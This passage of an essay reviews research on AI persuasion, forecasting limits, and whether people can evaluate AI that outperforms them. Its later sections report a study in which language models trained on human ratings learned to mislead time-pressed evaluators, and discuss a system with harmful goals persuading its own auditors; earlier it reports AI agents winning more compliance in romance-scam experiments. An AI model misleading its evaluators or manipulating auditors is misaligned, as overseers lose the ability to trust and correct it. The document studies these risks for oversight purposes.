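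Logarithmic returns diminish but have no maximum, so the argument for a ceiling depends on why the larger models did better. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether each message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they controlled for these basics, model size no longer clearly predicted persuasiveness, and the largest models already got the basics right every time. The estimated ceiling was about 12 points, though training a model specifically to persuade might raise it. None of the models' messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

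*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between messages from language models and from people (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But an average over many experiments can hide large differences between them, and a language model can't answer each objection as it comes up when it sends only a single message.

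### Conversations and factual claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between 76,977 people in Britain and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Talking with a model changed opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. The team then measured how much different changes to the AI increased its persuasiveness.

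| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' finished models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

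The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The reward model was a second AI system, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This selection made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The earlier study had therefore found a limit on how much size alone could increase persuasiveness, but developers could still increase it in other ways.

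Most of the successful changes also led the AI to make more factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. But the claims also became less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims themselves don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

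Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate.

Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring messages to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. This result roughly agrees with the British study on tailoring but conflicts with it on conversation. The evidence that conversation helps seems fairly solid, since the British study found this effect with two different models and very large samples.

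### Debate champions and canvassers

Earlier experiments mostly compared AI with ordinary people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared it with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used experts instead, in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners texted with a partner about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or legalizing assisted suicide. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a person or an AI.

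The researchers gave the human side a good chance. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

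| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these leads. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average, while the best individual among 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9. Elite debaters moved opinion just 3.6 points more than random members of the public, so if the researchers had tested only people, they might have concluded that the experts were close to the limit.

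Coaching did not clearly help the debaters. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they gained only 1.0 point in a direct before-and-after comparison, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

Making the AI's replies shorter and slower made much more difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

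At equal length and speed, the debaters were about as persuasive as the machine. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are near the limit, but fits badly with their claim that speed matters in few tasks outside games. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

The rules also slowed the human persuaders, because nobody could paste text and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a file of prepared answers might have closed part of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting allows people simple tools of this kind.

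AI systems may be approaching a limit on how persuasive they can be in short text conversations. The newer GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points in the 2025 study, and the AI systems in the first two expert experiments averaged 13.9, not far below the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in 2025. The studies used different issues, though, so the comparison is rough.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A revised version of the 2026 paper adds a follow-up survey of listeners from the first two experiments, conducted a median of ten months later. By then the effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially.

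### Whether a donation is against self-interest

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.4 pence compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by 17.2 pence, about 2.7 times as much.

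The difference of 10.8 pence is better established than the ratio, because the interval for the canvassers' own effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave listeners a new £1 and could no longer detect any influence on donations.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the earlier £20 test because people often give to charity voluntarily. That objection applies at least as well to £1. Research on petitions also supports the objection. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address, by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI mostly got people to act on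 views they already held. Its effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the cause.

The same research found no correlation between how well a version of the AI changed opinions and how well it got people to sign. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. AI's lead over debaters on policy questions is therefore weak evidence about whether it could get people to do something harmful.

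The donation result still makes the prediction less plausible. The canvassers had a great deal of experience with this charity, yet they were far from the best possible result. If trained people have so much room to improve when they ask for a donation, Narayanan and Kapoor need to explain why trained people would have almost none when the request is harmful.

One possible reason is that nearly everyone would refuse, whoever asked. Suppose a trained person could get 1 listener in 100 to do something harmful and an AI system could get 3. The gap would be two percentage points, but the AI would cause three times as much harm with the same number of conversations. It is unclear whether that difference would count under Narayanan and Kapoor's word "meaningfully".

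### Purchases, false beliefs and fraud

In some studies, the persuasion comes closer to harming the listener. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chat models told to persuade praised sponsored books and added warnings and caveats when describing the alternatives. Without those instructions, they described sponsored and other books similarly. A shopper who follows such advice may buy a worse book, but the loss is small, and a human salesperson might be just as persuasive.

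In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote them, and later corrections reversed the change in belief. Believing a false theory may be bad for someone, but the participants did not have to act on their beliefs.

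Fraud is the closest match to the prediction. In romance-baiting, a scammer builds an emotional relationship with a victim before luring them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day controlled study in which participants exchanged messages with an AI agent or a human operator. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The conversations also went on far longer than 14 minutes. But participants' savings were not at stake, so the study mainly measured the trust that a scammer would later exploit.

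Records of real fraud could show what happens when the victim has a lot to lose. The most useful figure would be the share of contacted people who lose money, compared between AI and human scammers working from similar lists. Total losses would be misleading. If an AI scammer holds 10,000 conversations while a person holds 100, and both succeed 1% of the time, the AI defrauds 100 people and the person defrauds one, although they are equally persuasive. Unreported crimes would also make the figures less reliable.

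### A fairer test of the prediction

Researchers can't ethically persuade people to do something dangerous, but they could test requests that benefit only the persuader. Suppose participants earn £20, and either an AI system or an experienced salesperson urges them to put it into an investment that loses half its value on average. The researchers would refund all losses afterward. If the salesperson persuaded 10% of participants and the AI persuaded 20%, about 200 participants in each group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

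Such an experiment requires deception, which participants can accept in advance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers instructed an AI to argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. They told the AI that participants had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and would learn the right answers afterward. But people who expect deception may be unusually suspicious, or they may take risks because they trust the researchers to keep them safe.

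*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) proposes measuring both how often models use manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behavior change. Both measurements would be useful, since a model could persuade people by honest argument or use many manipulative tactics that don't work. Even a well-designed experiment would involve only modest losses. It could show that AI is better than trained people at getting someone to waste £20, but not that it could talk an engineer into disabling a safety system.

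### When the listener is the evaluator

Persuasion matters to the argument from noise because it is one of the capabilities on which people are supposed to stay close to AI, and because it can affect the judgment of the person who evaluates an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could try to influence the people who audit it. A system might forecast no better than a team of experts and still persuade them that a bad forecast was good. Step 4, that people can evaluate the system's work, would then fail even if step 3 were true.

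The self-interest condition offers little protection in oversight. An auditor who approves a dangerous plan because she finds the arguments convincing doesn't think she is acting against her interests. Her job is to form beliefs about a system's work, so tests of belief are more relevant to oversight than tests that measure donations. Narayanan and Kapoor do have good reason to set aside tests of belief when the question is whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

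Evaluation by reasons, or inspecting a system's argument before the outcome is known, seems especially vulnerable. If an auditor needed five minutes to check each of the 37 factual claims in a typical AI conversation, she would need about three hours to check a 14-minute conversation. If she checked only a few, the number of claims could impress her without her knowing how many were true.

Auditors have advantages over the listeners in these experiments. They can take their time, consult colleagues and look for evidence against what the system tells them. Knowledge of the subject may also help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Auditors can also often check a claim against a record or a calculation, whereas the policy questions in the experiments had no correct answer.

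The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that an organization could also protect itself by limiting how much a system may write to its auditors and how quickly it may reply. Other software can enforce a word limit without the system's cooperation. An instruction to be accurate might also help, but a system with harmful goals could ignore it.

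## Records from weather forecasting and financial markets

Meteorologists have estimated how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, whereas nobody can calculate how persuasive a speaker could be. Meteorologists have also scored their forecasts for decades, so their records show what happens as predictors approach a limit. Financial markets have long records too, but traders compete, so the price they have to beat becomes more accurate whenever a rival improves.

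### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually score a global forecast by its anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal, typically in pressure patterns about five kilometers up. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a score of about 0.6 or higher counts as useful.

The most accurate global forecasts have long come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that ECMWF forecasts were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days thirty years later. The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather* describes a gain of one day per decade, so that a one-week forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. In 2016, five-day forecasts of an Atlantic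 storm's position had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

Most of the progress has come at middle time horizons. Three-day forecasts of pressure patterns have little room to improve because they are already about 97% accurate, according to Voronoi. Near the limit, improvements are small because the weather is so hard to predict. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that a November 2024 upgrade of ECMWF's model reduced errors in northern winter temperatures by 11% one day ahead but only 2% ten days ahead. Barak and Edelman expected this pattern for long horizons.

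However, weather shows that step 1 of the four-step argument can be true while step 2 is false. The atmosphere was just as chaotic fifty years ago, when forecasts more than a day ahead were of dubious use, according to The Irish Times. Forecasters have since come closer to the limit with satellites, better physics and much faster computers, while someone who has only the view from a window is still about as far from it as ever.

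### AI models in daily use

Traditional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the air will move. AI models instead use about 40 years of past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere develops into the next. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, and GenCast, published in 2024, showed that AI models could forecast as well as physics-based ones. ECMWF began running its own AI model, AIFS, in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble version, which makes 51 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show how uncertain the forecast is.

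Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the medium-range errors of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of its physical model. For rain and snow, the improvement adds half a day to a day of forecast range. For large-scale pressure patterns, Haiden and colleagues estimate that AI models lead by about a third of a day. That equals about three years of ordinary progress, at the usual rate of one day of range gained per decade.

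AI models do worse than physical models on some forecasts. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones more accurately than the physical model but underestimates their strength. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, and found the physical model substantially better at every range from 1 to 15 days. ECMWF's advisers had reported that AIFS forecast wind better, especially over Europe, and that it did best over flat land. AIFS may miss the effects of hills and coasts because its grid is about 30 km, compared with about 9 km for the physical model. Most of the difference disappeared when Kocsis and Baran corrected both models for their past errors.

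AIFS still depends on physical models. One helped reconstruct the past weather that AIFS learned from, and another supplies the estimate of current conditions that each forecast starts from. AI models' lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain them, because the physical models keep improving. ECMWF announced upgrades to both of its systems in 2026, so these scores may already be out of date.

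AIFS and GraphCast forecast pressure patterns with almost the same skill, but they learned from the same archive, so the similarity is weak evidence of a limit. AI's clearest advantage so far is efficiency. AIFS runs about ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

### Two weeks, or perhaps a month

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit of useful forecasts by running ECMWF's physical model repeatedly from slightly different starting states. The differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements in one set of runs and a tenth as large in another. The smaller differences extended useful forecasts by up to five days, which puts the limit at about two weeks for weather outside the tropics.

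One example is a severe cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. A weather model's forecast made 15 days earlier missed it. Another run of the model, from almost the same starting state, predicted extreme cold in the United States instead.

On this estimate, forecasters could extend their range by about five more days, but they would need measurements ten times more precise. At the historical pace, that would take about fifty years. An AI model that could already forecast those five extra days would have a valuable lead, but no machine could have a much larger one.

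The estimate assumes the model behaves like the real atmosphere, and other meteorologists questioned the method. Zhang's co-authors defended it in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). A separate experiment by Falko Judt, which Hosansky (2019) describes in *Confronting the unpredictable*, estimated the limit at two to three weeks.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) poses a more radical challenge. Vonich and Hakim started GraphCast from the recorded weather on a given day, compared its forecast with what happened, calculated how to change the starting values to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted values reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. In another 61 cases, which they adjusted over 32 days, the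 forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that the model is supposed to predict. The starting values may also work so well because Vonich and Hakim fitted them to GraphCast's peculiarities, rather than because the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead. To check, they gave the same values to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. In four-day forecasts, the adjustments cut the error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. A good part of the improvement therefore seems specific to GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could use only some of the adjusted values.

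Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjusted forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of the same model. They argue that if small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting values could have produced an accurate four-week forecast. Their result makes the two-week limit somewhat less certain for large weather patterns, but it doesn't show forecasters how to find the right starting values in advance. GraphCast may also be easier to predict than the atmosphere.

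### Why AI models miss the butterfly effect

AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect, the fast growth of very small errors that Lorenz described. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent probabilistic models. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but very small errors grew too slowly at first.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the lack of a butterfly effect in some AI weather models to their training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A model can learn the average effect of small eddies on a storm without representing the eddies, so it avoids the rapid growth of errors in them. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time shows no butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that steps forward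 one hour at a time shows something like the effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days.

That comparison has a weakness, because a model that takes 24 steps a day also has more chances to add its own errors. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in a toy system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The models given all the variables at full detail reproduced the system's behavior best, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of models given only the slow variables at longer intervals.

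This helps explain how AI models can be accurate while getting some of the physics wrong. It also makes them poorly suited to measuring the limit itself, because a model in which small errors don't grow quickly may look predictable for a month even if the atmosphere is not. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the missing physics may partly explain why AI models struggle to forecast extremes that have no precedent in their training data, which are some of the forecasts people most need.

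The success of AI models is also a reason for caution about limits from scarce data, because a limit calculated for one method may not hold for a better one. An earlier estimate put the data needed to forecast the weather from past records alone at about 10³⁰ years, but 40 years turned out to be enough. The estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for a day when the whole atmosphere looked almost the same. Neural networks instead learn how weather develops over a few hours, and can apply what they learn in one region to another. It is less clear whether political forecasting can improve in the same way, because political behavior, unlike the movement of air, does not follow the same laws everywhere.

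### What human forecasters add

Weather services still employ people to correct the models' forecasts, and some have measured how well the corrections work. In 2014 David Novak and colleagues at the US Weather Prediction Center reported that its forecasters had beaten the main American models by 20 to 40% on heavy rain one day ahead, and ECMWF's model by 5 to 15%. Their corrections to extreme rain forecasts helped most at short range.

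However, the forecasters did not beat the best automatic product available at about the same time, which averaged many model runs and corrected them for past errors and local geography. So a statistical correction could make most of the improvements that people made to a raw model's forecasts. That record predates AI weather models, and the human contribution to accuracy is probably smaller now.

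People remain more useful where a model is slow or its output needs interpretation. A forecaster watching radar can issue a tornado warning minutes ahead, and a forecaster advising a city can explain what a 30% chance of flooding means for deciding whether to close roads. Neither task requires better long-range forecasts than a machine's.

### Why a market price is hard to beat

Suppose public information made it clear that a share trading at $100 would be worth $110 next week. Traders who noticed would buy at once and keep buying until the price was close to $110, which would remove the opportunity. Weather forecasting is different because the atmosphere does not change in response to a forecast.

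A market price already includes the judgments of the best-informed traders, so a trader profits only by knowing something the price does not yet reflect. Whenever one of those traders improves, the others find it harder to make money, even if their own forecasts are as good as before.

In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 patterns that academic studies had reported in share returns. Profits from trading on these patterns were 26% lower in data the original studies had not used, which suggests that some patterns had been partly luck. After publication, profits were 58% lower. Traders who had read the studies probably caused much of the further decline.

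Competition cannot remove every pattern from prices. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices reflected everything research could reveal, nobody would pay for research, so some profit has to remain for those who find new information. But most professional investors do not earn that profit. According to scorecards from S&P Dow Jones Indices, roughly nine in ten American funds that pick large-company shares do worse than the market index over 15 years, partly because of their fees.

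### The Medallion fund

Some traders have done far better than that record, which weakens it as evidence that trained people are near the limit. The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund trades by computer on patterns in prices. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that the fund earned an average of 66% a year from 1988 to 2018, or 39% after its very high fees. Before fees, it made money in all 31 years, which would have a chance of about one in two billion if each year were a coin toss.

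Luck cannot plausibly explain this record, even allowing for the thousands of less successful funds that get little attention. The profits also seem to be real, because in 2021 people connected with the firm agreed to pay the US government as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute over taxes on those profits.

Medallion's forecasts were apparently only a little better than chance. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, later the firm's co-chief executive, as saying that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. Like Kelly's gambler, the fund made its money by using a small edge many times.

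Such an edge shrinks as a fund grows. Renaissance kept Medallion at around $10 billion, paid out the profits and closed it to outsiders, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. If the fund had reinvested all its profits and still earned 39% a year, it would have grown from $10 billion to about $270 billion in ten years. The firm also runs much bigger, slower-trading funds for outside investors. In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained 76% while the largest of these lost about a fifth of its value.

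Medallion is evidence against step 2, because it made large profits for three decades despite thousands of well-paid, well-equipped competitors. But it was also a team of people with computers, so its record shows how far one such team can get ahead of others and is weak evidence about the gap between people and AI.

### Thirty-five dollars into two million

Several AI forecasting companies claimed similar success in 2026. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, a rival company, started with $100,000 on Kalshi and gained 6% between June and September. It also told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the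 market rose or fell.

These figures come from the companies, which sell forecasts and gain from the publicity. None of the reports mentions an independent audit. Developers whose bots lost money had no reason to tell a journalist, so the reported successes are a selected sample.

Luck could plausibly explain the Kalshi figure. On fairly priced bets, the chance of multiplying one's money 55,000-fold is at most 1 in 55,000, however one bets. If a million people tried, up to about 18 would succeed on average without any skill. A place among the ten best returns ever is therefore weak evidence of skill by itself. Skill is more likely here because Preseen's bot had also come third in the spring Metaculus Cup, a result that wasn't singled out for the bot's trading profits.

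Even if the whole gain came from skill, it wouldn't require forecasts far beyond human ability. By Kelly's formula, a bettor with a 53.3% chance of winning each of 5,000 successive even-money bets would typically get about the same growth. An edge of three percentage points over Kalshi's prices is also easier to get than the same edge over a team of superforecasters, because many of the people who set those prices are betting for fun.

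Another explanation, which Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten, is that AI is faster and more diligent. A good human forecaster might spend hours finding a mispriced market and hours more analyzing it, but be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of markets a week. He thinks the best human forecasters probably beat the stock market too.

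FutureSearch's gain on Kalshi is too small to be good evidence of skill. If its $100,000 had gone into 100 independent, fairly priced, even-money bets of $1,000 each, luck alone would have produced a gain of 6% or more about 30% of the time. The claim about the stock market would be much more impressive if it held up for several years. Over a few months, a portfolio can beat the market by 25% because of a large risk that happened to pay off.

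An audit could quickly settle much of this. It would have to cover every account the company opened, including any it closed after losses, and the time and size of every trade. The auditor could also check whether prices later moved toward the bot's forecasts by more than the bot's own buying would explain. That would reveal an edge sooner than wins and losses, which depend more on chance.

The Preseen developer doesn't expect to multiply his money by the same factor again, which would give him more than $100 billion. He told Alexander that the supply of easy money on Kalshi is limited, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar systems were beginning to compete for what was left.

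### When a slight lead takes all the profit

If ECMWF improves its forecasts, farmers and airlines all benefit, and sharing the same forecast leaves none of them worse off. In a market, a trader profits from a forecast only if it is better than rivals' forecasts. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the true chance is 60%. One AI system estimates 59% and another 58%. If both bid for the contract, the better system buys it for just over 58 cents and makes almost 2 cents on average. The other makes nothing, although its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0003.

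Trading profits are therefore a poor measure of how far AI is ahead of people. A system that takes nearly all the money on Kalshi might forecast only slightly better than a good human team could. If every trader bought the same system, the profits would vanish but the prices would become more accurate, which would help anyone who uses them as forecasts.

Veniamin Veselovsky, the other founder of Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. He said AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets, leaving little for people who cannot afford them. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

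His worry about other countries shows that the same forecast can be used either way. A government that wants to know whether a drought will cause a famine needs only an accurate answer, and loses nothing if its neighbors have one too. If it wants to know whether a rival will back down in a crisis, it also matters whether the rival can forecast the government's next move a little better.

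## Whether people can evaluate systems that outperform them

A trader who buys forecasts from an AI system finds out within months whether they make money. But a government that relies on a forecast of a rival's behavior in a crisis sees only one outcome, and may never learn whether the advice was good or lucky. Step 4 of the argument from noise is that people can evaluate a system if their own results are nearly as good.

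When a system outperforms people, they could evaluate its decisions by their outcomes, or by the reasons for them before the outcomes are known. If the system is only slightly better than people, judging by outcomes takes longer, and experiments with human evaluators suggest that judging by reasons is still unreliable.

### How many outcomes an evaluator needs

Suppose a system's decisions succeed 52% of the time, and an evaluator wants to know whether that is better than the 50% she would expect from chance. She accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent cases she needs is

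*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the system succeeded 60% of the time, about 190 cases would be enough. If she also had to measure a human team's success rate, on separate cases, to compare it with the system's, she would need about 9,800 cases for each.

The time needed to collect 4,900 cases depends on how often results arrive. A lender that makes 100 small loans a day needs seven weeks, plus the time the loans take to run. A committee that makes one decision a week needs 94 years. A weather service can score every forecast against the next day's measurements in many places at once. If it covers 20 regions that are far enough apart to count as independent, it needs about eight months.

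A company's ten-year strategy produces one result per decade. Even that result is hard to interpret, because nobody sees what would have happened under the strategy the board rejected. Poker researchers could subtract the luck of the deal from their results, but nobody knows the odds well enough to do that for a company's strategy.

### Faults that noise hides

Noise offers some protection, because when success depends mostly on luck, choosing the worse of two options usually does little harm. Suppose a company lets an AI system make 1,000 purchasing decisions a year, each worth $10,000 if it succeeds, and a fault lowers the success rate from 52% to 50%. The expected loss per decision is only $200.

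Over a year, though, the company loses about 20 successes to the fault, worth $200,000 in total. The yearly number of successes typically varies by about 16 in either direction through luck alone, so one bad year is weak evidence of a fault, and the mistakes can continue. The company would need almost five years to collect 4,900 decisions, and by then the fault would have cost it about $1 million.

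Rare disasters are even harder to detect this way. If a system makes 4,900 decisions without a disaster, its disaster rate could still be as high as one in 1,600 decisions, at the usual 95% confidence level. A record of ordinary decisions is also poor evidence about unusual ones, unless there is reason to think the system behaves the same way when the stakes are high. Someone who worries about a single catastrophic decision therefore cannot rely on outcomes and has to judge the system's reasons.

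### Approval without correctness

Developers already depend on this kind of judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that people would rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training improves answers or only makes them look better.

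Researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. Paid evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run. The 35 people who judged the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the 10 who judged the programs were students with programming experience.

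| Task and source of the training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers became barely more correct in any of the three cases. Evaluators who read the arguments in the first row did worse than chance. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

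The models in this experiment had only about seven billion parameters and are now far out of date, and the evaluators were in a hurry. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could do the task. This makes the result a bigger problem for step 4, because the evaluators failed at work that people can do. The failure came from training a model on human approval and then using human approval to check it, not from abilities beyond human reach.

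### Equal scores and different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, come closest to testing the situation in step 4, where people and a machine get similar results. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items related to AI safety. For example, people had to decide whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether a factual claim was true. The human answer to each item was the most common answer among three people.

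The human groups were nearly as accurate as Anthropic's Sonnet model (62.5% versus 65.3%), but they were not good at spotting its mistakes. On the items Sonnet got wrong, the groups were right only 36.7% of the time, because many items were hard for both.

People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. So when only one side was right, it was people about 45% of the time. A disagreement was a good reason to look more closely at an item, but it wasn't enough to tell which side was wrong.

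Someone who always knew whether to believe the human or the model would have scored 78.0%, so human judgment contained information that the model lacked. It contained more of this information than a second AI model did, since two models tended to make the same mistakes. But Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to use it. They tried 260 setups for choosing automatically between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing their confidence. Even with the best rule for each setup, picked after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better of the two alone.

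The participants were paid online workers rather than specialists, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models scored below 70%. Experts with more time would probably catch more errors. Still, the experiment shows why comparing average scores is a poor way to judge whether people can oversee a model. Two students who both get 65% on an exam can correct each other's work only if they fail different questions.

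### What happens when AI helps the evaluator

The usual proposal for closing the gap is to give evaluators an AI assistant. In one version of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. It rose by 7.3 points on the items Sonnet got right by itself, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. When Google's Gemini split the task into smaller parts and filled in most of them, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

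People who had help were less likely to notice the model's mistakes, which is what they were there to do. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help. These comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. An organization that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop and think that the second kind of help had worked.

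*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder version of the same problem on 122 items the AI model was unsure about. Seeing the model's top two answers helped people on the items it got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers.

It seems to matter how much of the AI's opinion the evaluator sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, some of them false. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

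On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence scores were lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Handing just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was only about 1.6 points because people judged just 15% of the sentences and were 11 points more accurate on them. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff after seeing which one worked best, so the result may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

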